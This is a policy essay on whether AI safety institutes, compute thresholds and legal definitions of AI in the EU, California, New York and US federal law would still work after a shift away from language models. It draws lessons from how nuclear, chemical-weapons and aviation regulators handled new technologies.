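# How much of today's AI safety institutions and regulation would survive a change of AI architecture

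## What has been built, and what would count as a change of AI architecture?

In 2023 governments began founding institutes to test advanced artificial intelligence, writing laws to define it and hiring people who understand it. They were thinking almost entirely of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. At the end of 2026 the most capable AI systems are still language models, working as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. But AI researchers have changed methods before, and several well-funded laboratories now exist to change them again. If one succeeds, some of what governments have built will keep working and some will not, depending on fairly small details such as the wording of a definition or the kind of output a test can score.

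### Language models and their training

A language model continues a stretch of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings, called parameters, that nobody writes by hand. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of mostly human text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. Leading models used around 15 trillion tokens by early 2025, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), a legal essay on what happens to AI law when pretraining matters less.

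Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model makes an attempt, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Pretraining trains a model to imitate what people wrote, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, such as running a program to see whether it works. Because it does not need examples of the right answer, it can take a system past what people already know how to do, at least where somebody can write a good scoring rule.

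Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Regulators care about this number because of the scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls reliably as its data and compute grow. Caputo explains that compute appealed to regulators because very large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so officials could see who was attempting one, roughly estimate how capable the model would be, and leave everyone else alone.

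### The assets at issue

Six kinds of asset have come out of this period.

- AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI, usually without power to compel companies. Britain's, the AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power.
- Pre-release access lets outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. The UK institute has such access to leading models, by agreement with the companies that make them.
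- Legal definitions and thresholds settle which systems a law covers. The EU AI Act puts special duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.
- Management standards, and the audits that check them, concern how an organisation finds and handles risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of 2023, is one against which outside auditors can certify a company.
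- Incident reporting creates a record of what went wrong. Under the EU Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and the steps they took to correct them.
- Trained staff are the people in government who can tell whether a company's account of its own system is true. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from industry and academic laboratories.

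These assets, together with legal powers and working relationships, make up a government's regulatory capacity, meaning its ability to apply rules to a technology. The assets are linked. In Britain a single body holds the institute, the access and most of the staff, so anything that happens to that body affects all three.

### Three test cases

An architectural shift here means a change in how developers build or train the most capable AI, large enough that facts true of language models no longer hold for it. A bigger language model would not count. Different shifts would affect different facts, so three cases with real research behind them make a better test than a single imagined successor.

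The reasoning-model case has already happened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Longer chains use more computation per question and tend to produce better answers. Ability therefore came to depend on reinforcement learning and on computation at answer time, as well as on the size of the pretraining run. When Caputo wrote in February 2025, the press was reporting that several leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, though other observers disputed that pretraining had stalled. The legal difficulty is the same either way, because measuring one source of ability is a weaker guide to what a model can do once there are several. Much else stayed the same, which makes this the mildest of the three cases. Reasoning models still read and write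 text, the same companies led the field, and testers could still put questions to the models.

The large non-language case is a general agent trained at great expense on video, simulation or its own experience. It does not produce text, nor does it produce images or video from text. Nobody has built one that rivals the best language models, but at least two companies have each raised more than a billion dollars to try to build something close to it.

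One is Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, the Paris company of the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI is working on a world model, which Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes as an AI's internal representation of its environment, which it can use to try out decisions before acting. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun explained his version to Gamble, an investor in the company, using the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall when released, but nobody can predict in which direction. A program that must predict every pixel of the next video frame has to guess the direction anyway, and LeCun says he spent about ten years failing with such programs.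 His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and then predicts the next description. It plans by searching through the predicted results of possible actions. AMI's first targets include industrial process control and robotics, and a system of this kind could in principle run a chemical plant without being able to write a sentence.

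The other company is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London after leading work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*) and has since arranged for computing power from Google Cloud. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes an agent that is meant to learn without pretraining or imitation, entirely from the consequences of its own actions in an artificial world.

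Real products may use language more than the test case does. World Labs, another company in the field, sells a system that turns text or pictures into three-dimensional scenes, and a text prompt is the kind of feature that existing laws and tests can cover. LeCun himself expects future systems to use language as an interface. A non-language agent with a language model attached would fall between today's systems and the large non-language case.

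The low-compute case is a general learner that becomes dangerous after at most 10^24 operations of training, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might work, gives the fullest statement of it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He reasons from the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across some 100 million similar units. He argues that the design of the whole brain is simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, yet people went from the savannah to farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. He concludes that a compact and very general learning algorithm exists, though nobody has yet worked out what it is. Based on his views about what the brain computes, he guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would need something like one consumer gaming chip and a thousandth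 of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He also thinks that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in essentially every domain.

Brains do learn with few resources, but the figure for a gaming chip is less certain. It rests on contested estimates of how much computation brains do, which Byrnes defends elsewhere and not in the essay. In a long reply beneath the essay, a commenter accepts that training might eventually need so little hardware but denies that the first versions would. The commenter argues that early versions of a new method are inefficient, so developers would probably run them on large clusters, perhaps in combination with language models. On this view, somebody would automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence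 on a gaming chip. The commenter adds that chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill. The disagreement matters to regulators because they might notice an early phase that needs large clusters.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, is taking a different approach to learning with little compute. In 2026 he and Khurram Javed left the company Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab. Its goal, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Sutton and Javed argue that standard training methods adjust all the parameters in response to each error and so learn noise along with the pattern. Their method adjusts parameters selectively, favouring signals that predict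 something, and learns from a stream of experience without storing it. A current data-centre chip performs very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so a year at 20 watts would come to less than 10^21 operations, or less than 10^24 even on hardware a hundred times as efficient. Nobody has built such an agent, but the programme also casts doubt on the assumption in most AI rules that training ends at some point and leaves a finished model to examine.

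### Who expects a shift

LeCun says language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which two optic nerves of a million fibres each, carrying about one byte per second per fibre, have delivered some 10^14 bytes. That is roughly as much as all the text used to pretrain a language model. The comparison is suggestive at best, because one moment of vision closely resembles the next, and raw bytes overstate how much there is to learn from it. LeCun (2026), in slides from April, also states that generative models built on tokens do not work for continuous, noisy data such as video. Others in the field are pursuing generative models despite his view, among them Google DeepMind, whose Genie 3 generates, frame by frame, worlds that a user can walk through.

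The Decoder reports that Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they learn from human knowledge. Sutton is more guarded than the other two. He said in a lecture covered by The Tech (2026) that we will have to see whether an opposing approach eventually supersedes language models. All three men now run companies whose value depends on whether that happens, though each held such views before founding his company.

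Most of the field that studies AI risk takes the other side. Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance, including staff at the government institutes, see language models as a continuous path to superintelligence. He bases this figure on his impression, not a survey. He adds that many of them will agree, if asked, that methods might change, but then answer every other question as if they won't. At least one of his own forecasts has held up poorly. In June 2025 he predicted that language models would remain everyday productivity aids, comparable to a programmer's code editor.

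Some people think the two camps need not disagree about dates. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) grants for the sake of argument that language models will fall short, and asks how long the next breakthrough would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its simplest form, the chance that a situation which has lasted *a* years will last another *x* is *a*/(*a* + *x*). The transformer, the design behind language models, appeared nine years before he wrote. With *a* = 9, the formula gives three quarters when *x* = 3, which means a one-in-four chance of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives about five years. These numbers deserve little weight, because each rests on a single interval and on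 his choice of inventions. Alexander's other argument is stronger. Laboratories have little reason to gamble on a new method while the old one still improves with scale, and if it stops improving, they already own the computers needed to scale up its replacement. A shift could then come quickly from inside the companies that governments already deal with.

### Specific and transferable assets

Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), calls an asset specific if its owner cannot redeploy it to other uses or users without losing productive value. A standard example in economics comes from the early car industry. In 1919, Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to other car makers at once or without cost (Klein 2009, *Asset specificity and holdups*).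 *Asset Specificity* (Snyder 2024) measures specificity by the value an asset loses when it moves to its next best use. An asset is transferable to the extent that it keeps its value in that move.

Williamson wanted to explain why firms buy their suppliers instead of contracting with them, but two of his observations also apply here. The first is that assets can become more specialised without anybody deciding they should, because people learn by doing. An engineer who spends three years testing chatbots becomes better at testing chatbots. The second is that specialisation is partly a design choice, since a buyer can ask for a less specialised product and accept somewhat worse performance. A bank of written questions about making pathogens may be the best available test of a language model and useless for an agent that cannot read, while a secure building, or a pay scale that attracts engineers,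 would be useful for either. Choosing the specialised asset can still be reasonable, because it performs better now and loses value only if the technology changes.

### Three ways to lose value

An asset can fail because the rule no longer covers the new system. Byrnes's learner, at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would fall below the EU Act's compute threshold by a factor of 500. The Act's wording can also leave gaps. Caputo notes that it refers to "models", while whole systems and agents may be becoming the larger source of risk. The remedy is legal and may require only an amendment, provided that somebody sees the need in time.

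A rule can also apply to the system but require the wrong measurement. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that keeps learning after its release. It might not understand something on the day of the test but work it out a month later, so an honest result would be out of date without anyone knowing. Redrafting the law would not fix this, because someone has to invent a better measurement, which takes research and people able to do it. The failure is also harder to notice, because reports keep arriving and their numbers look normal.

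Finally, the institution, or the legal instrument that gave it its work, may no longer exist when the architecture changes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to how AI is trained. The US AI Safety Institute, founded the day after the order, still exists under a different name. Losses of this kind should be counted separately from those caused by a change of architecture. An institute that a government closes in 2027 could not help with a new kind of AI in 2030, even if its methods were transferable, and one that stays open could spend those years improving tests for systems that no longer matter.

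## What happened to other regulators when their technology changed?

Three regulators in older fields have had to deal with technologies their rules were not written for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received applications for reactors unlike the ones its rules describe. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) faced nerve agents that were missing from its lists. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify aircraft that are part helicopter and part aeroplane. Each organisation kept its broad legal powers and much of its method, but had to rewrite detailed technical requirements. The quickest rewrite took a little over two years and the slowest took decades.

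### Nuclear reactors

The large power reactors operating in the United States are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the core. Other designs use gas, liquid metal or molten salt. The NRC's predecessor issued the basic licensing rules, Part 50, in 1956. They require a permit to build a plant and then a licence to run it. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which lets a company get both approvals in one step. Officials developed both sets of rules while licensing light-water reactors, so many of the requirements suit only that technology. For example, under these rules officials expected a single containment structure around the reactor and tested safety against a fixed list of failures.

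The rules still applied to a company with a different design. It had to ask for an exemption from each requirement that did not fit, or describe its reactor in terms meant for another machine. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls these exemptions and workarounds costly and time-intensive. Even so, by April 2026 the NRC had approved some applications that used its newer, risk-based method for non-light-water designs and was reviewing others, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), also a law firm's guide. In a draft analysis from 2023, the NRC estimated that new rules would save the agency and a single applicant a combined $53.6 million to $68.2 million. That gives a rough idea of what the mismatch cost, although the forecast was made well before the rules were final.

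The NRC had long anticipated the problem. It issued a policy statement on advanced reactors in 1986. In 2007 it studied whether it could base licensing on risk and performance, and in 2020 it endorsed an industry method for doing so. Parts 50 and 52 stayed in place throughout. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to produce a "technology-inclusive" framework by the end of 2027. The NRC published a proposal in October 2024 and received 158 comments, some of which criticized earlier drafts as too rigid. Its chairman acknowledged in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) that some parties had considered earlier versions unusable. The final rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, 20 months before the deadline but seven years after Congress ordered it and 40 years after the policy statement.

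Under the older rules, an applicant mostly has to show that its plant has the required features. Part 53 instead requires it to show that the plant would keep people safe, with much more freedom over how. For the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand, the rule limits the radiation dose that a person near the plant could receive to 25 rem over two hours. Regulators can apply the same limit whether water or molten salt cools the core.

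For other accidents, the applicant proposes its own measures of overall risk, which need the NRC's approval, and supports them with probabilistic risk assessment or a similar method. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the possible failures of equipment and people, and estimate how often each sequence would happen and how much harm it would do. They multiply frequency by harm and add up the results to get a total risk, which they can compare across very different designs. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that this kind of analysis mostly had a supporting role under Parts 50 and 52, but under Part 53 it is central to classifying equipment and planning for emergencies and security.

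Risk assessment therefore transferred best. Morgan Lewis points out that companies had used it voluntarily for many years, and the NRC could build new rules on it. It still needs a new model of each plant, and engineers have less experience of how an unfamiliar fuel or coolant can fail. Many legal procedures carried over too. The combined licences and standard design approvals in Part 53 derive from Part 52, and the new rule relies on the NRC's existing standards for radiation protection. The NRC left many of the specific design instructions out of Part 53, including the general design criteria and the fixed failure scenarios. Applicants who prefer Parts 50 and 52 can still use them.

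The NRC did not need new powers to inspect new kinds of reactor and enforce its rules on them, because those powers came with its role as the licensing authority. But the content of inspections does change. Part 50 refers to specific engineering codes for testing equipment in service, while Part 53 lets each operator develop a programme that suits its design. Inspectors who know the old codes well will therefore have to learn more about each plant.

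It is harder to tell how well staff expertise transferred. NRC staff reviewed non-light-water applications under the old rules and drafted the new ones, so they were clearly able to learn. But Part 53 is probably harder for them to apply than the old rules were. Orrick expects the NRC to give more weight and scrutiny to each applicant's own safety analysis, and judging that analysis takes more skill than checking for a required feature. Before Part 53 took effect, NRC officials said they expected to approve designs under it within 18 months. The first reviews will test that forecast.

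Some of the changes had little to do with reactor technology. In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable." The proposed version of Part 53 would have required operators to apply that principle to public exposure. The final version omits the phrase, and the NRC said that a reference to its general radiation standards was enough. The NRC also made it easier for companies to show that they can pay for construction. A regulator that reopens its rules for a new technology may end up renegotiating other protections too.

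Even a technology-inclusive rule has limits. Part 53 does not apply to fusion machines, for which the NRC is writing separate rules.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad ban with specific lists. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The lists, called schedules, identify chemicals and families of chemicals for verification. States have to declare facilities that work with Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, and accept inspections of them. The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but these routine checks cover only listed chemicals.

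Novichoks, a group of nerve agents reportedly developed by Soviet scientists, were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Kelle (2022), who worked at the OPCW for most of the period, recounts how they were added in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Books and articles had described the agents for years. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered them in 2011 but had no information that it could verify. In March 2018, somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter.

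The ban applied immediately, because it did not depend on the lists. The OPCW's technical methods also worked on an unlisted chemical. Its team collected samples, several laboratories analysed them independently, and the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the substance within six weeks of the attack.

Changing the lists took much longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal proposal in October 2018, and Russia made a rival one. Each side's proposal met an objection that sent it to the full conference of member states, which adopted the joint proposal and an amended version of Russia's in November 2019. The changes, the first to the lists since the Convention came into force, took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

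The two sides disagreed about how broad the new entries should be. Kelle estimates that the joint proposal's descriptions covered at least 3 × 10^11 molecules, most of which nobody had ever made. Russia's version of the same families covered seven. Critics of the broad version pointed out that it might include substances with fairly low toxicity. A narrow version avoids that problem, but a chemist could get around it by slightly changing the molecule.

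The broad version also soon proved too narrow. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The OPCW found that the poison combined features of chemicals added to the lists in June but was not itself listed. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated, though he still considers lists useful for verification.

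Listing the new chemicals also created work for the OPCW's staff and for governments. The Convention did not say how states should declare work on newly listed chemicals, so the staff adapted the existing rules. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out four situations that a state might be in, and gave undeclared facilities already working with the chemicals until 2 October 2020 to come forward. Governments had to check their own laws. ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* records that Australia amended its chemical weapons regulations to match. The OPCW also had to add the new agents to its reference database for chemical analysis, which it did in decisions of March 2021 and March 2022, about three and four years after the Salisbury attack.

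In February 2026, five governments invoked the purpose-based ban over a different poison. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) announced that laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison. The governments said they were reporting Russia to the OPCW for breaching the Convention, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). Russia denied the accusation and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, as Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports. Article II gives that argument little support, because it includes toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

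Even a definition this broad needs someone willing to enforce it. After the 2020 poisoning, the OPCW had a team ready to visit Russia, but it never went. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states sent formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. The Convention also lets states demand a short-notice "challenge inspection", but when Kelle wrote, none had used that power against Russia.

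### Powered-lift aircraft

A powered-lift aircraft takes off vertically like a helicopter and then flies on wings like an aeroplane. Most electric air taxis now being developed in the United States work this way. Before such an aircraft can enter commercial service, the FAA has to approve its design through type certification. GAO's *Electric Aircraft*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes two routes. The FAA can apply an existing set of standards, such as those for small aeroplanes, and add special conditions for new features. If an aircraft fits no existing category, the FAA can create a "special class" and assemble requirements from several sets of standards.

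The FAA had defined powered lift as a category more than 20 years earlier but had never written airworthiness standards for it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Regulatory Gaps and Lack of Consensus Hindered FAA's Progress* that the agency then made limited progress for over four years in deciding which route to use. Smart Cities Dive reports that developers expected the aeroplane route because FAA executives had pointed them towards it. According to *DOT*, an article in FLYING magazine, the FAA had decided to drop the powered-lift category, but it reversed that decision a year later, after some changes among its senior staff. In spring 2022 it told the industry that it would use the special-class route.

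The change surprised companies that had already planned their certification work. The FAA disputed the inspector general's account of its internal discussions. AVweb's *With DOT Audit Ongoing, FAA Reverses On eVTOL Certification Criteria* reports that the FAA also said the new route would not delay anyone because it would keep the safety standards for small aeroplanes.

The FAA's existing standards largely carried over to powered-lift aircraft. *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) confirms that the FAA is applying many of its rules for ordinary small aeroplanes. Its requirements for an aircraft from Joby Aviation combine existing standards for small aircraft, engines and propellers. The FAA did have to add rules on pilot training and operations, which it issued in November 2024, some of them in a temporary regulation that can last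 until 2035. In July 2025 it published general guidelines for certifying powered-lift designs, so that it would not have to start afresh with each one.

Certification of individual aircraft has been slow. Between 2018 and March 2026 the FAA received 14 special-class applications for electric vertical take-off aircraft, but it issued requirements for only two of the aircraft, Joby's and Archer Aviation's. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the FAA had not yet certified any. The FAA's indecision explains only part of the delay, because a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years to certify and developers often have to redesign and retest.

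The small-aeroplane rules were fairly easy to reuse because many of them specify how an aircraft must perform and leave the design to the manufacturer. The FAA's standards for large aircraft are more prescriptive. A 2022 National Academies study cited by GAO found that those standards offer no route to certification for hybrid or fully electric aircraft, and that rewriting them would probably be extremely slow and expensive. The FAA has no plans for a complete rewrite. It has time to wait, because large battery-powered airliners are unlikely to enter service within 20 years.

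Staff knowledge transferred less easily than the standards did. Four of the seven manufacturers that GAO interviewed complained that the FAA had too few experts in electric propulsion. In July 2025 two FAA certification branches told GAO they were short of eight people with suitable experience. Their engineers were learning about the new technology on the job, alongside their other duties. By March 2026 the FAA said shortages were not holding up electric projects. GAO had recommended in 2021 that the FAA measure skill gaps across all its most important occupations, but the FAA had not yet done so.

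### Limits of the comparison

Companies cannot go ahead without the approval of the two US agencies, an advantage that most AI regulators lack. If a reactor does not fit the rules, its developer has to wait or seek an exemption, and so has a strong reason to explain the technology to the NRC. But an AI system that does not fit a law's definitions can go ahead without the law's checks, and its developer may have no duty to tell anyone.

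The NRC and the FAA also had decades of legal authority and regular budgets behind them, and the NRC lasted long enough to spend 40 years on one problem. Even so, politics interrupted some of the work. The FAA planned to use an advisory committee to update its standards for electric engines, but the Department of Transportation ended the committee's memberships in August 2025. In March 2026 the FAA was still waiting for new members so that it could assign the task. The AI institutes are only a few years old, and they could lose a larger share of their experience in a similar interruption.

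Both agencies could also say fairly clearly what they wanted to prevent. The NRC could drop many of its design instructions because it could measure radiation dose instead. AI regulators have no comparable unit for the harm a general-purpose system might do, so they would find it harder to write a rule that sets the required result and leaves the method open.

New reactors and aircraft also arrived slowly and in public view. Only 23 of the 16,788 certification projects the FAA has received since 2018 involve electric propulsion, so a few specialists could learn about it while everyone else continued their usual work. AI could change faster, possibly within the three years covered by Alexander's one-in-four estimate. Of the three regulators, only the OPCW changed its rules in under three years, and it started after the Salisbury attack.

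Novichoks are a closer parallel to an AI method that a company keeps secret. The OPCW's scientists had considered rumours about them seven years before the Salisbury poisoning, but nobody who knew the details had given the scientists anything they could check. When the OPCW asked its member states for information in 2018, only Russia publicly acknowledged responding, and it sent mostly copies of published papers and patents.

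## Would legal definitions of AI models cover systems that are not language models?

The EU AI Act defines AI by what it can do, so its definitions would cover a capable agent that cannot write a sentence. But the European Commission has also published a simpler, narrower test for everyday use, which the same agent would fail. In the United States, the federal definition is broad but carries few duties. California and New York regulate models trained on a "broad data set", which may not describe an agent that learns from its own experience.

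### The broad definitions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 3* describes an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the seven elements the Commission finds in this definition, and none of them concerns language. An agent that reads the sensors in a chemical plant and adjusts the valves would be an AI system.

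That status brings few duties by itself. The Act attaches most of its rules for systems to particular uses, such as hiring or the safe supply of electricity. An agent put to one of those uses would have to meet the rules whatever its design. A company that built a very capable agent for some other purpose might have almost no duties under this part of the Act.

The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable AI apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. The definition uses the word "including" before it mentions self-supervision, a kind of training in which a model predicts hidden or future parts of its data. Self-supervised models are therefore one example, and an agent that learned entirely by reinforcement could also qualify. artificialintelligenceact.eu's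 *Recital 97*, one of the Act's explanatory recitals, supports this reading by saying that the definition should rest on a model's "key functional characteristics".

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order a recall and impose fines. It can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even when its training compute is below the threshold. It cannot designate an agent that falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model.

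Some of the duties would mean little for a non-language agent even if the definition covered it. Providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, but an agent that learned in a simulator may have used hardly any copyrighted material. If the Commission classed the agent as a systemic-risk model, its provider would also have to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties would be as useful as they are for a language model.

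### The Commission's output test

The statute does not explain how a company should decide whether its model is general enough. The European Commission wanted conditions that were "simple to check" and set them out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

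The Commission chose these outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It added that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." This was a fair description of the models on sale in 2025, but LeCun and Silver are betting that it will stop being true.

The guidelines include worked examples, most of them about models that took 10^24 FLOP to train:

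- A model trained on a broad range of internet text is in scope. It generates language, and the breadth of its training suggests broad ability.
- A model that only transcribes speech is out of scope. It passes the output test, but it does a single narrow job.
- A model that only plays chess or video games is out of scope. It fails the output test, and its narrowness confirms the result.
- A model that only simulates weather or physical systems is out of scope for the same reasons.

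In these examples, the output test either gives the right answer or includes a model that is too narrow. The Commission gives no example of the opposite error, where the test excludes a model that can do a wide range of things, as it does in the large non-language case.

Under the guidelines, a model that fails the test is still a general-purpose model if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission also says on its website that the test is "not an absolute rule". The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Act's broad definition legally takes precedence over the test.

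The output test would probably matter a lot, because companies assess their own models first. A company that had trained an agent in simulated worlds would find that its agent fails the test and that an example about video games resembles its own work. If it decided not to notify anyone, officials would have to discover the agent and then show that its abilities were broad, which they have no agreed way to do. According to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a summary of the earlier draft by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the EU's AI Office considered capability benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably. The final guidelines say only that the Commission may take benchmarks into account in future.

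Small details of wording could decide whether a system is covered. The Commission counts computer code as text, so an agent that writes control programs for a factory could pass the test, while one that sends signals straight to the machines would fail. The test refers to generating images from text, but in two examples, about sharpening images and filling in their missing parts, the Commission treats the ability to generate images as enough. It is therefore unclear whether a world model that predicts video from a camera, without any text prompt, would pass.

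The European Commission could fix these problems fairly quickly. It opened its consultation on 22 April 2025 and published the final guidelines on 18 July. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that in those three months it raised the compute figure tenfold, rewrote the list of outputs and stopped describing the test as a legal presumption. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was far slower with Part 53. The European Commission has also promised to review the guidelines when changes in technology make it necessary, but this depends on someone recognising the need.

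### Models and systems

The Act deliberately distinguishes models from systems. This suits the language-model business, in which one company trains a model and many others build products on it, but it suits some other designs less well. In LeCun's approach, the world model cannot carry out a task without a separate planning procedure, though the two together might carry out many. A company with a system built this way could therefore argue that the system is very capable but contains no general-purpose model.

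The Act has a category for systems with many purposes, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 100* describes them as systems with a general-purpose model inside. A system that gets its breadth from combining narrower parts, such as a world model and a planner, does not obviously qualify. The Commission could reasonably treat those parts as one model. In its guidelines, it interprets the word "model" broadly because developers merge, compress and modify models in ways that make boundaries hard to draw. It has not yet had to decide such a case.

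A product that generates language may raise the same problem. If a developer attaches an ordinary language model to a world model so that customers can give it instructions, the product generates language but the world model still does not. Whether the product passes the output test then depends on whether officials treat it as one model or two.

Classification would also affect who supervises the product. The AI Office, where the EU's specialists work, monitors a system only when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. If there is no such model, national authorities do most of the supervision. A mistake in classification could therefore leave officials with less relevant experience supervising an unusually capable agent.

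The Commission's account of a model's lifecycle is similarly biased towards language models. It begins with "the large pre-training run", which an agent like the one Silver describes would not have. The rest of the account fits a continually learning system fairly well. Further development by the provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, during which the provider must keep its documents current and, for a systemic-risk model, assess risks continuously. The rules fit less well when the system learns on a customer's premises. A customer who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, and the Commission's guideline threshold is extra training that uses more than a third of the original compute. Few customers do that much fine-tuning today, but a system that learned all day from its work could pass the threshold through ordinary use.

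### Training data in California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency and safety at frontier developers, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as something machine-based, with some autonomy, that infers from inputs how to generate outputs. This is close to the EU's definition of an AI *system*. Because SB 53 doesn't separate models from systems as EU law does, a world model and its planner could together count as one model.

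The law then narrows its scope by defining a foundation model as one that is trained on a "broad data set", "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model above a compute threshold, which a large non-language system would presumably exceed.

An agent trained on millions of hours of varied video should satisfy these conditions. An agent that learns from its own actions is harder to classify, because its developer never assembles a data set. Many reinforcement learning methods store the agent's experience and train on it repeatedly, and a court might reasonably call that record a data set, but Sutton and Javed's method would not keep one. The phrase "generality of output" could also cause trouble, because a robot controller that performs tasks as different as cooking and building an engine might send the same few kinds of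 signal to its motors in each. A court that considered the law's purpose would probably disregard this, but the company would have an argument that is not available under the EU's statutory definition.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, including the one for foundation models. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had covered any AI model whose training exceeded set amounts of compute and money, regardless of its data or breadth. That wording was more likely to cover a non-language agent. The amendment lets companies follow one standard in both states, but any gap in one state's law is now likely to exist in the other's.

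From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a foundation model, which contains the words "data set". Legislators would have to enact any change.

### The federal definition and "Super Intelligence"

US federal law has had a standing definition of AI since 2021. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for "a given set of human-defined objectives". President Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy adopted this definition (Federal Register, 2025).

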